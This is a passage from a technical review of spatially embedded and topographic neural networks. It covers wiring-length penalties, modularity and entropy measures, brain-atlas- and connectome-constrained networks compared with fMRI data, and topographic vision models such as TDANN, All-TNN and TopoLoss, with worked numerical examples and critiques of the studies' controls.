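Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, and hⱼ is the activity of unit j. A strong connection adds little to the penalty if it comes from a unit with low activity. This penalty produced the four channels without any noise. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, also produced them, because losing a more active unit causes a larger error.

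In the simplest network Qian and colleagues tested, a linear one with a single hidden layer that only had to copy its inputs, L1 made the wiring sparse but not modular. This counts against the idea that sparsity is always enough, but it need not conflict with the modular L1 networks in the seRNN work. The seRNN researchers measured Q in recurrent networks, while Qian and colleagues looked for groups of units that receive the same inputs. The result for Qian and colleagues' deeper networks is unclear because L1 made the wiring so sparse that the method for counting modules became unstable.

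Noise creates modules only if the task consists of separable parts, and the modules were much weaker when the units' outputs levelled off at high input. The number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate parts. When the task required combining two of the inputs, the network mixed them in a single layer and kept the channels apart elsewhere. The modules thus followed the structure of the task, even though the units had no positions. Qian and colleagues had to sort the units with a clustering algorithm to make the channels visible.

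### What distance adds to the score

A distance penalty can raise Q for a purely geometric reason. If one unit is close to two others, those two can't be very far from each other. Short connections therefore tend to link groups of units that are all near one another, and such groups count as modules.

The seRNN's own 5 by 5 by 4 grid shows how large this effect can be. If every unit connects only to its immediate neighbours, with equal strength, and we cut the grid into eight roughly equal blocks, 170 of the 235 links (0.72) lie inside a block. The share expected by chance is 0.14, so Q is about 0.59. This is well within the range for strong communities, even though the network has learned nothing and the cuts are arbitrary, so Bullinaria was right to worry about building in a bias. Trained spatial networks keep many longer connections and usually score much lower, but some of their advantage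 in Q over L1 networks could come from this effect.

Sheeran and colleagues, who measured the entropy of the weights, also tested the two parts of the seRNN penalty separately. They trained one group of networks with plain L1, one with only the distance term, one with only the communicability term and one with both terms. Each group contained 1,000 networks with continuous activity and 100 spiking networks, trained over a range of penalty strengths.

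To calculate the entropy, one divides each connection's strength by the sum of the strengths, which gives shares p that add up to 1. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the entropy is then:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Four equally strong connections have shares of 0.25 each and an entropy of 2 bits. If one connection holds 0.7 of the strength and the other three hold 0.1 each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits.

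In the seRNNs, entropy fell linearly as modularity rose, with both kinds of activity, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Distance alone gave the lowest entropy of the four penalties, so the concentration of strength does not depend on the communicability factor. Communicability was also more concentrated in the seRNNs than in the L1 networks, with fewer pairs having especially easy communication.

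Entropy is only indirect evidence for Sheeran and colleagues' conclusion that the spatial penalty allows fewer modular arrangements than L1 does. It describes how one network distributes its strength, so two networks could have the same low entropy and completely different wiring. Comparing the wiring of networks trained from different random starts would test the conclusion more directly.

Entropy also doesn't measure location, since moving the units around the box would leave it unchanged. Low entropy may simply result from penalising connections unequally. On this grid, the penalty on a connection between opposite corners is 6.4 times that on one between neighbours, and such large differences in penalty should produce unequal weights even if the differences have nothing to do with space.

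### Units with the same job, in the same place

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional modules, whose units are active in the same tasks, from anatomical modules, whose units also lie close together and connect strongly to one another. Networks trained on many related tasks can develop functional modules without anatomical ones.

Liu and colleagues placed 400 recurrent units on a square sheet and trained the network on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The tasks shared many component steps. The loss combined an L1 penalty on all weights, including the input and output weights, with a distance penalty on the recurrent weights.

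The training program could also swap the positions of two units if this shortened the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it can bring strongly connected units together in one move. Without swaps, a network that already performs well may keep its long connections, because small changes to the weights would first make its answers worse.

After training, only about 100 units were important, and they lay near the middle of the sheet. Liu and colleagues grouped them by how much their activity varied in each task. To see how compact the groups were, they counted the units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours and measured how widely each group was spread. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. The groups were far more compact than the shuffled ones in the spatial networks, but no more compact than chance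 in the networks with L1 or no penalty.

The L1 result was inevitable because L1 ignores position. The result with the wiring penalty is more informative, because the penalty brought units with the same function together even though the loss did not reward neighbours for being similar. This supports the link between similar responses and shared wiring that topographic vision models rely on, but starts from wiring instead of responses.

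A useful test would be to train a network with L1 and only afterwards swap its units to shorten the wiring. If its functional groups then became compact, they must already have been densely connected, and distance would only have arranged them. If they stayed scattered, the distance penalty must have changed the wiring itself. Liu and colleagues' comparison does not distinguish these possibilities or separate the effect of the penalty from that of the swaps.

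In the spatial networks, connection strength fell quickly with distance but had a second, smaller peak at about 0.6 times the side of the sheet. Liu and colleagues suggest that these longer connections probably link different modules. A preference for short wire alone would not produce this peak, so some long connections may remain because they help the network perform the task.

The 20 tasks have the same weakness as the seRNN's grid task, in that units connected only to themselves can solve them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 84 tasks that require units to interact, this time with the units in a single row. The functional groups were again compact. With the 20 tasks and the square sheet, the spatial method balanced accuracy and sparsity better than L1, but with the 84 tasks the two were about equal.

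### When units can move and distance takes time

Swapping leaves the set of available positions fixed. If units could move freely and distance only added a penalty, they would probably all gather at one point, where connections incur almost no penalty, and the pressure toward modules would disappear. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* avoids this collapse by making distance useful. Signals take longer to reach more distant units, and the network can use these delays to recognize temporal patterns.

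The spiking networks in that work learned to recognize spoken digits by adjusting both their weights and the positions of their 128 recurrent units on a plane. Training calculated whether a longer or shorter delay on each connection would reduce the error, then moved each unit in the direction that best fit those changes across its connections. The networks learned only 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 separate delays, and were about as accurate as networks that learned every delay independently.

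Mészáros and colleagues compared three versions: one with free delays and an L1 penalty, one with learned positions and the same penalty, and one with learned positions and an L1 penalty scaled by distance. They divided the distances by their average so that, at the same λ, the scaled penalty was about as strong overall as the plain one. The penalty changed only the weights and did not pull the units together.

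With the distance-scaled penalty, modularity kept rising as the penalty grew stronger. In the other two versions, it rose somewhat but stopped before the strongest setting. That setting is a poor basis for comparison, though, because the networks with plain L1 no longer relied on their recurrent connections, which could all be removed without reducing accuracy.

Plain L1 increased clustering, measured by the number and strength of closed triangles, more than the distance-scaled penalty did, especially in networks with learned positions. Distance therefore does not strengthen every feature of brain-like wiring. It most clearly affected wiring efficiency, which measures how well a network's strong weights match its short connections. Efficiency was higher with learned positions than with free delays, and highest when the penalty also depended on distance.

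Delays made some difference even without any penalty. When the researchers removed the longest 5% to 30% of connections, networks with learned positions lost less accuracy than those with free delays, and the remaining networks were more modular. This suggests that the spatial networks relied more on local connections, but the test somewhat favored them. Most delays in the free-delay networks were still zero after training, so removing the longest ones took away many of the delays that those networks had learned to use. In the spatial networks, inputs for similar sound frequencies also sent their strongest signals to the same part of the plane.

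Distance is needed to explain where modules lie and why connections weaken with length, because a loss that ignores position is the same for every layout. Modules can form without it, as they do in the evolved networks with a limited number of connections and in the noisy networks. How much distance adds to modularity is harder to determine. One useful control would randomly reassign the seRNN's distances among pairs of units. Some connections would still be penalized more than others, but the lightly penalized ones would no longer form local groups. If modularity fell to the level of L1 networks, the extra modularity would come from geometry, and if it stayed high, unequal penalties would be enough.

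## Does it matter whether the layout is that of a real brain?

The seRNN's units sit on an even grid and all receive the same inputs, so positions on the grid differ mainly in their distance from the edge. In a brain, the spacing is uneven and position is related to function. Signals from the eyes, for example, reach the cortex at the back of the head. Several groups have therefore replaced the grid with measured anatomy. To test whether the measurements matter, they would have to train a second network with an equally orderly but anatomically wrong layout, and few have done so.

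### One unit for each brain area

Rovný and colleagues placed their network's 246 units at the positions of the regions in a human brain atlas. Besides penalizing long connections, they added a term that pulled the distribution of the network's communicability values towards that of one person's brain scan, without prescribing which regions should communicate well. Training determined all the weights. The networks solved the grid task perfectly, and their weight tables came to resemble the scanned person's. But the resemblance was partly a training target, and the comparison network had neither the length penalty nor the communicability term, so the contribution of the atlas positions is unknown.

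Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025), in *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, based their model more closely on anatomy. They placed units at the centres of cortical areas in the macaque or the human and measured distances along the folded surface. Inputs entered only through the primary areas for vision and touch. In tasks answered with an eye movement, the output came only from the frontal eye fields, which help control gaze. Signals therefore had to travel across the cortex, which they never have to do in a seRNN.

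The connection weights could change, but some versions of the network had a penalty that rose when the total strength of an area's incoming connections departed from its number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on neurons where excitatory connections arrive. The researchers had spine counts for 27 macaque areas and estimated the rest.

Individual networks learned between 12 and 26 tasks, many with over 95% accuracy. The best models penalized both long connections and departures from the spine counts. Their connection strength fell exponentially with distance, as it does in real cortex, but only with an L2 distance penalty. An L1 penalty shrinks weak and strong connections at the same rate, so it probably eliminated long connections instead of leaving them weak. Sevenster and colleagues compared several loss functions but do not report testing a scrambled layout. Any distance penalty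 weakens long connections, so the decay is little evidence that the macaque's particular layout matters.

### Restricting the inputs made the task harder

The August 2026 study *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* separates the effect of restricted inputs from the effect of layout. Beyh and colleagues trained networks of 100 units, one for each region of the left hemisphere in a standard atlas. They compared three designs, with 100 networks of each:

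- unconstrained networks, in which every unit received the inputs and contributed to the output
- masked networks, in which only 14 visual regions received inputs and only 27 regions of the default mode network, a set of association areas, produced the output
- spatial networks, which had the same masks plus a term based on the straight-line distances between regions

The spatial term was λ(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the recurrent weights and the closeness of the regions they connect. Unlike a wiring cost, which doubles when every weight doubles, this term stays the same. A long connection also adds nothing to it as long as the overall pattern of weights matches closeness. Because the weights keep their signs, a strongly negative long connection can increase r.

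The networks saw a sample stimulus, then three test stimuli separated by delays, and had to respond only to the one that matched the sample. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. The unconstrained networks reached 92%, the masked ones 74% and the spatial ones 76%. The unconstrained networks also learned fastest, levelling off after about 4,000 rounds of training, compared with 21,000 for the masked networks and 12,000 for the spatial ones. Brain geometry nearly halved the training time of networks with restricted inputs, but raised their final accuracy by only two percentage points.

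Beyh (2025, *BHI Symposium Poster Winner Ahmad Beyh*) reported in an earlier poster that masked networks could do a simple go/no-go task without the spatial term and needed it only for a harder matching task. *bioRNNS*, an earlier abstract from the project, describes a version that replaced physical distance with the distance between regions on the scale from sensory to higher-order areas. These networks also outperformed standard ones when inputs and outputs were restricted, so the help with learning does not seem to require the brain's physical layout.

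The spatial term may speed up learning because the recurrent weights start very close to zero, so at first almost no signal gets from the visual units to the output units. The term quickly builds a regular pattern of connections that the network can use for the task. If this is right, a scrambled layout should speed up learning about as much as the true one. Beyh and colleagues trained networks with scrambled layouts, but they tested how well those networks matched brain activity, not how fast they learned.

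### Smooth patterns match the brain too easily

To compare the networks with real brains, the researchers used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. The recordings came from 100 adults doing a different memory task and were not used in training. From each network, the researchers took the five patterns of activity across the 100 regions that accounted for most of its variation, then measured how much of the fMRI signal these patterns could reproduce. Any five patterns would reproduce some of it, so they compared the result with 1,000 random sets of five. On average, the spatial networks scored 5.5 standard deviations above the random sets, while the other two designs did about as well as the random sets.

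That comparison alone would be misleading. In fMRI recordings, activity in neighbouring regions tends to rise and fall together, and the spatial term makes neighbouring units do the same. Random patterns are not smooth, so a network could match the recordings better than they do merely by being smooth. This is a known problem in brain mapping. *The role of network connectivity and transcriptomic vulnerability*, on tissue loss in multiple sclerosis, notes that smoothness can inflate the apparent significance of a match between two brain maps.

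The usual remedy is a spin test. Researchers project the cortex onto a sphere, rotate the sphere randomly and give each region the position where it lands. Neighbouring regions mostly stay neighbours, but a visual region may end up where a motor region belongs. The method is imperfect, and *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* examines, among other things, whether discarding the poorest rotations improves the test's statistics.

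Beyh and colleagues generated 200 smooth but scrambled arrangements and retrained five networks on each. These networks beat the random patterns by 3.4 standard deviations on average, but none of the arrangements did as well as the true one. Smoothness therefore accounts for roughly three fifths of the effect, and the true arrangement adds the rest. The study reports that only spatial networks predicted brain activity. That is true when they are compared with the masked and unconstrained networks, but networks with the wrong arrangement also predicted it, though less well.

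The rest of the effect is hard to interpret because scrambling could lower the score in two ways. Scrambling keeps the same 100 positions and changes only which region occupies each one. Region names affect the network only by determining where inputs enter and outputs leave. A scrambled network is therefore equivalent to one with the true layout, except that its inputs and outputs are in the wrong places and the researchers compare its units with the wrong parts of the brain. One could separate these two effects by rotating the labels of the original networks without retraining them. If the score fell just as far, the wrong labels would explain the whole drop.

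The spatial networks also reproduced the main axis of the human cortex, which runs from sensory to association areas. Their patterns explained 49% of the variation along this axis, compared with 4% for the other designs and 68% for the fMRI data. Beyh and colleagues stress that they never gave the networks this axis, but they did put the inputs in a sensory system towards one end of it and the outputs in an association system towards the other. A smooth network might simply fill in the gradient between them.

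### Geometry first, then the task

The spatial networks went through three phases during training. At first, their weights quickly came to reflect how close the brain regions are to each other, while accuracy stayed at zero and the match with fMRI was near chance. Then the match rose sharply, mostly before accuracy did. In the last phase, accuracy climbed and the weights moved partly away from the brain's geometry, but the match stayed high. At the same degree of resemblance to brain geometry, the fMRI match score was about 1.5 early in training and 6.3 late.

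Geometry could be expected to come first, because the network can reduce the spatial term from the first step, independently of the task, but can learn the task only once signals reach the output. The order may therefore reflect the loss and the tiny starting weights more than how brains develop. The later move away from the brain's geometry is more informative, because the task must have caused it while the spatial term was still pulling the weights the other way.

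The 59 units that neither received inputs nor produced outputs developed longer connections, tighter clusters and well-connected hubs as they retreated. These changes were fastest before the networks had mastered the task, so the researchers suggested that brain-like wiring may help with learning. Timing alone can't establish that; one would have to block the long connections or the hubs and see whether learning suffers.

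Beyh and colleagues also fed random noise into the trained networks. Most of the match with fMRI came from patterns that appeared with both noise and task inputs, although the task inputs also made a separate contribution. The researchers attribute these shared patterns to geometry. But the networks had already learned the task, and the match was poor early in training, when the weights followed geometry most closely, so the shared patterns may depend as much on learning as on layout.

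### Real neurons from a mouse

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (June 2026) works at a much finer scale. Shakiba and colleagues used a dataset that records the positions, connections and activity of the same neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Their main networks had 312 units, one per neuron. The data could supply the units' positions, the starting weights (larger between neurons that were active together) and a target distribution of communicability, taken from the real wiring. Training then changed the recurrent weights. The control layout was an artificial grid, so the study does not test real positions against scrambled ones.

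The table gives average accuracy in percent for eight of the eleven variants. The goal task is the seRNN's grid task. In the dots task, the network decides which of two directions dominates a noisy signal, and in go/no-go, it remembers whether to respond. "Factor" means communicability multiplies the distance penalty, as in the seRNN, and "target" means the network had to match the real distribution.

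| Starting weights | Layout | Communicability | Goal | Dots | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (L1) | None | 62.5 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Standard | Grid | Factor | 62.4 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Standard | Real | None | 78.7 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Standard | Real | Factor | 62.8 | 81.2 | 93.9 |
| From activity | Real | Factor | 91.7 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| From activity, shuffled | Real | Factor | 95.0 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
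| From activity | Grid | Target | 96.3 | 86.2 | 92.7 |
| From activity | Real | Target | 98.5 | 88.0 | 95.1 |

Starting weights based on activity helped most. With standard starting weights and the communicability factor, real positions raised accuracy over the grid by about 31 points on the dots task and 44 on go/no-go, but by almost nothing on the goal task. With activity-based starting weights and the communicability target, this advantage was only 1 to 3 points and was not statistically significant on any task. Shuffling the starting weights so that they no longer matched the neurons' positions made no significant difference either.

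The low scores near the top of the table are suspicious, because go/no-go only requires remembering one of two signals for a short time. All variants used a λ of 0.3, but the communicability factor weakens the penalty at any given λ, here by more than a hundredfold at the start of training. The plain L1 networks may therefore have lost the connections they needed to remember the signal.

A similar problem may affect the comparison of layouts. Shakiba and colleagues scaled the neurons' coordinates to run from 0 to 1 but do not describe doing the same for the grid. If neighbouring grid units were a distance of 1 apart, as in the original seRNN, the grid networks had roughly ten times the penalty. Penalty strength can't explain everything, since the factor lowered accuracy on the goal task when positions were real. They also say that the differences persisted under moderate changes to the settings,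 though that would not cover a hundredfold difference.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) analyses this kind of bias in models of the fly brain. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured settings until the real wiring works, then reuse them for shuffled wiring, which tends to favour the real wiring. Tuning each wiring separately is fairer, though it may require settings that no fly has. In a model of the fly's learning centre, the real wiring beat one kind of shuffle by 0.09 in accuracy after separate tuning, but lost to it by 0.09 when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies. Other results held under every procedure, including the finding that a model of the fly's sense of direction needs the real layout of connections.

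Starting weights can create the same bias. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that a network with the fly's visual wiring had much lower error than a random one after five training steps (0.51 against 0.70). But both networks had started from weights trained on the fly's wiring. When they started from the same untrained weights, the gap disappeared.

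### A better model of the brain need not be a better network

The match with fMRI shows that the distances between regions and the places where signals enter and leave are enough to produce part of the large-scale pattern of human brain activity, without any fitting to brain scans. Geometry is therefore a plausible cause of that pattern, although other mechanisms could also produce it.

The August 2026 study is not evidence that engineers should copy the brain's layout. Its unconstrained networks matched brain activity no better than chance, but they were the most accurate and learned about three times as fast as the spatial ones. The spatial term helped only after the researchers restricted the inputs and outputs, which an engineer has no reason to do.

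When real wiring beats randomized versions of itself, the cause may be a more general property than the brain's particular layout. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) used maps of human brain connections as fixed recurrent networks and trained only the output. The real maps did better than rewired ones, but in adults 28% to 75% of the advantage came from how strengths were assigned to connections rather than from which regions were connected. An artificial small-world network with the same size, number of connections and weights did at least as well as the brain maps.

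Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, compared the fly's real wiring with altered wiring to test the role of wire length. They kept the neurons' positions and trained only the strengths of existing connections. The real wiring did better than shuffled versions with the same distribution of connection lengths. Random wiring with no limit on length did better still, telling circles from stars with 70% accuracy, against 64% for the real wiring.

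Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for the amount of wire it uses. However, random wiring also beat it after they deleted connections from the random wiring until its total length equalled the fly's. The remaining connections were fewer than the fly's but longer on average. Signals had only three steps to get from the eye to the output, and long connections took no more time than short ones, which gave long connections an advantage they would not have in a fly. Distance doesn't slow signals in most artificial networks either, so a layout that evolved to save wire and time may help them little unless the hardware penalizes long connections.

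## How is a vision model trained to form maps?

Most topographic vision models start from a convolutional network, where the order of a layer's filters is arbitrary. To get a map, modellers must assign each unit a position on a cortical sheet and train the network in a way that encourages neighbouring units to be similar. Most designs do this by smoothing the units' responses or weights. One model instead penalizes the length of connections, and its results show that smoothing and penalizing connection length are not interchangeable.

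### Sorting the features of a finished network

Kohonen's self-organizing map dates from 1982 and does not need a deep network. It is a grid of units, each with a list of weights as long as the input. For every input x, the unit whose weights fit best is the winner, and all the units then move towards the input:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) (x − wᵢ)

dᵢ is the distance on the grid between unit i and the winner, ε is the learning rate, and σ sets how far the winner's influence reaches. Margalit and colleagues used an ε of 0.02 and a σ of 2.5 for one of the maps they compared with the TDANN. The winner then moves 2% of the way to the input, a unit five places away moves about 0.3%, and a unit ten places away hardly moves. Neighbours keep moving towards the same inputs and end up with similar weights, while distant units can still win for other inputs.

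Early maps of this kind learned from simple inputs such as bars of different tilts. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, instead fitted a map to the features of a deep network, and regions selective for faces and scenes appeared on it. In a similar procedure, Margalit and colleagues showed 50,000 photographs to AlexNet, an early convolutional network already trained to recognize objects, and recorded the responses of its last layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each set of responses to four numbers. They then trained a map of 200 by 200 units on these numbers for 200,000 steps. A map unit's response to a new image is a weighted sum of the four numbers computed from AlexNet's responses to that image, using the unit's own weights.

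The map therefore has 40,000 units, but each unit's response is a weighted sum of the same four numbers. AlexNet never changes, so such a map can show how a brain might lay out a given set of features, but not how the need for a layout might affect which features the brain learns. That is enough for some purposes. *Structured interconnectivity optimizes neural geometry for balancing specificity and generalization* uses a map of AlexNet's features to study the effect of connections between neighbours, and *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* fits maps to models of several senses.

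Running Kohonen's rule during training is harder. In *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried it in ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that many topographic models use. At every step, ordinary training changed the weights to improve recognition, and Kohonen's rule then moved the weights of all the filters in a layer towards those of the most active one. The two changes worked against each other. Most filters in the first layer came to detect coloured blobs, which are common in photographs but less useful than edges for recognizing objects.

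Dehghani and colleagues therefore developed a credit-based version, in which the winner is the filter with the largest gradient, meaning that the recognition loss is currently most sensitive to its weights. With this change, the first layer developed mostly edge detectors, and recognition suffered much less. The neighbourhood starts very wide and shrinks during training, so coarse order can form before fine detail. On an 8 by 8 sheet, the initial pull on a filter in the corner opposite the winner is almost half as strong as the pull on the winner's immediate neighbours.

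### Matching similarity to distance

In *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, Lee and DiCarlo (2019) gave each unit in one late layer of AlexNet a random position. They then trained the network to classify images, with a term in the loss that penalized two units if the similarity between their responses differed from what recordings of macaque neurons would predict for the distance between them.

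The later TDANN of Margalit and colleagues has a sheet for every convolutional layer of ResNet-18 except the very first. The sheets have realistic sizes. The one that stands for the primary visual cortex (V1), for example, measures 13 square centimetres, the area of human V1 that handles the central 7 degrees of vision. Building the model takes six steps:

1. Train ResNet-18 on the task alone.
2. Place each unit according to the part of the image it sees.
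3. Show the network striped gratings and try swapping pairs of nearby units, undoing any swap that makes neighbours' responses less alike.
4. Freeze the positions.
5. Discard the trained weights and start again from random ones.
6. Train the network on the task loss and the spatial loss together.

Step 3 makes 500 swap attempts in each of 10,000 randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The swapping is necessary because a convolutional network shares its filters. If training changes one unit's filter to suit its neighbours, the same filter changes for units all over the sheet, and these may have quite different neighbours. In an arbitrary layout, different units would almost certainly need conflicting changes to the same filter. Swapping finds a layout in which these changes are compatible. Since step 5 erases what each filter detects, the layout mainly preserves which filters lie next to each other.

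The spatial loss compares pairs of units within a neighbourhood:

spatial loss = 1 − corr(r, 1/(d + 1))

For each pair, r is the correlation between the two units' responses to a batch of images, and d is their distance on the sheet. The outer correlation, taken over all pairs, is high if nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. The total loss adds up the layers:

total loss = task loss + Σ αₖ SLₖ

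where SLₖ is the spatial loss of layer k and αₖ its weight, which Margalit and colleagues set to 0.25 for every layer.

Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, each respond most strongly to edges at a particular tilt, and these tilts increase in equal steps from A to D. The responses of two units have a correlation of 0.8 if their tilts are one step apart, 0.4 if two steps apart and 0 if three steps apart. The units sit on a line at positions 0 to 3, either in the smooth order A, B, C, D or in the shuffled order B, D, A, C.

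| Distance d | 1/(d + 1) | Response correlations, smooth order | Response correlations, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the smooth order, the response correlations closely match the second column (a correlation of 0.98), so the spatial loss is about 0.02. In the shuffled order, the correlation is −0.86 and the loss is 1.86. With an α of 0.25, the shuffled order adds 0.47 to the total loss. The units' positions are frozen, so training can lower this loss only by changing what the units respond to. Making all four respond identically would not help, because near and distant pairs would then be equally correlated.

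An earlier form of the loss averaged the absolute difference between r and 1/(d + 1). In the example, it gives 0.21 for the smooth order and 0.36 for the shuffled one. Even the smooth order is penalized because neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, while the target is 0.5. On a small sheet, where all distances are short, 1/(d + 1) is close to 1 for every pair, so only nearly identical responses give a low loss. The newer version avoids this because it compares only the pattern of similarities, so halving every response correlation in the example would not change its value.

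The task loss can be the usual one for sorting photographs into the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Margalit and colleagues mainly used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. It makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to represent them similarly while keeping different photographs apart. At the same α, SimCLR produced much clearer category patches than training on labels.

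Other researchers have since used or extended the TDANN's loss. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TDSNNs*, adapted the approach to spiking networks with a loss that covers time as well as space. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a practical use of the sheet. The researchers slid a simulated electrode grid over it to find where the units' responses best matched those recorded by a real grid in a monkey's brain.

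### Separate weights for every place in the image

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) designed the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN). Each unit receives input from only a small part of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but learns its own weights instead of sharing filters with other units. They point out that the brain does not copy a change in one neuron's connections to neurons elsewhere. A convolutional network also detects the same features everywhere, even if its units are placed on a sheet, so it is a poor model of how vision differs between parts of the visual field.

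In place of a convolutional layer with 64 filters, the All-TNN has a layer with 64 units for each place in the image. It arranges each set of 64 in an 8 by 8 block and lays out the blocks in the same order as the places they respond to. The layout is fixed before training, and units don't need to be swapped because each one can adapt to its neighbours. The drawback is that a layer covering 50 by 50 places has 2,500 times as many weights as one with shared filters.

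The loss then compares the weights of each unit with those of the units to its right and below it:

smoothness loss = average of ½ [dist(w, w_right) + dist(w, w_below)]

The distance (dist) is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights. It is 0 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), which differ only in strength, and 1 for (1, 2) and (2, −1). The total training loss is the classification loss plus α times the sum of this average over the network's six layers, where α is 1, 10 or 100. Each sheet wraps around, so units at the right-hand edge are neighbours of those at the left. Otherwise the edges could create an artificial difference between the centre and the periphery.

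Lu and colleagues prefer smoothing weights to smoothing responses because units with similar weights detect similar features and therefore tend to be active together. Units that detect different features can also be active together if those features often occur together in photographs, as eyes and mouths do, and a loss based on responses would score such units as similar. But comparing weights can miss real similarity. If two inputs to a layer are nearly the same, one unit can weight the first heavily and its neighbour the second. The units will respond almost identically, yet the smoothness loss will score them as unrelated.

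The loss also pulls both units in a pair equally towards each other, so a unit that has found a useful feature moves towards a less useful neighbour. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may limit how well the network learns, and that an asymmetric loss could favour the more useful unit. They also acknowledge that maps in the brain may not arise from imposed smoothness.

### Rewarding a sheet that resembles its blurred copy

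The TopoLoss of Deb and colleagues also smooths weights but keeps the filters shared. Each filter gets one position on the sheet, which stands for all the units that use it, so a layer with 64 filters becomes an 8 by 8 sheet. If each filter covers 3 by 3 places in 64 input channels, it has 576 weights, and the sheet is a stack of 576 maps, one for each weight. A fully connected layer becomes a sheet in the same way, with one position for each output unit, so the method also works in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

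Training then blurs each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. The loss rewards similarity between the original map (Cᵢ) and the blurred one (Cᵢ′):

topographic loss = −(1/N) Σ cos(Cᵢ, Cᵢ′)

total loss = task loss + τ × topographic loss

N is the number of maps, and τ sets the strength. For example, suppose blurring a row of six weights means replacing each weight with the average of its group of three. Blurring leaves the row (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) unchanged, so the cosine is 1 and the topographic loss is −1. The row (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓), so the cosine falls to ⅓ and the loss rises to −⅓.

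Deb and colleagues took the idea from the brain's pruning of connections during development, and regard rapid variation across the sheet as noise that blurring removes. The comparison with pruning is loose, because TopoLoss does not delete any weights. The method needs no preliminary network, no swapping and no separate weights for each location. But the map is very coarse, and an 8 by 8 sheet can't show the detail of a TDANN layer, which may have hundreds of thousands of units. The map also has no retinotopy, because a filter's position on the sheet is unrelated to where in the image it applies.

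### Neighbours that share their ups and downs

*Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (Keller, Gao and Welling, 2021) derives its map from a statistical assumption. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a list of internal variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. Training favours accurate reconstruction while keeping the variables close to an assumed distribution, in which they are normally independent. In the topographic version, the assumed distribution makes neighbouring variables depend on one another.

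The encoder produces two sets of variables, and the model divides each variable in the first set by the square root of a local sum over the second set. Neighbouring variables share most of the terms in their sums, so when those terms are small, both variables tend to be large in magnitude. Their signs can differ because the sums affect only magnitude. Keller and colleagues applied this method to AlexNet's features, with 4,096 units on a 64 by 64 grid that wraps around at the edges. Clusters for faces, bodies and places formed without any labels.

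In *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization*, Qian, Dehghani and colleagues (2024) changed the network itself and trained it only to recognize objects. They put the filters of each ResNet-18 layer on a sheet and replaced every unit's activity with an average over its neighbours. The averaging area shrank during training so that finer structure could develop later. At the edges of the sheet, they filled in activity from the preceding layer, as if successive brain areas lay next to each other.

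The researchers conclude that local lateral connections may be enough to form maps, without any learning rule or loss that favours them. The loss does not favour maps, but averaging makes neighbouring units' outputs similar even without learning. If each unit's output is the average over a 5 by 5 area, adjacent units share 20 of the 25 values, so their outputs would have a correlation of 0.8 even if the values were independent and random. A map's smoothness is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it. The features that the clusters respond to are more informative, because the averaging does not determine them.

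### Penalizing the wires in a vision model

*A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) introduces the Interactive Topographic Network (ITN), a vision model trained with a direct penalty on wiring. The ITN begins with ResNet-50, a conventional network that extracts features from the image and has no spatial layout. Three further layers represent successive stages of the inferotemporal cortex, the region in monkeys that corresponds to the human ventral temporal cortex. Each layer is a grid of 32 by 32 positions, with connections within the layer and from one layer to the next. These three layers learn to recognize 100 categories each of faces, objects and scenes.

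They adapted the wiring loss from Jacobs and Jordan, whose small networks had developed some features of maps under a bias towards short connections:

wiring loss = Σ dᵢⱼ² wᵢⱼ² / (1 + wᵢⱼ²)

The penalty quadruples when the distance doubles. It also rises with the weight but levels off, because the fraction is 0.5 for a weight of 1, 0.9 for a weight of 3 and never exceeds 1. Strengthening an already strong connection therefore adds little to the penalty. Between layers, distance is measured as if the sheets lay on top of one another, so a connection to the same position in the next layer has no penalty.

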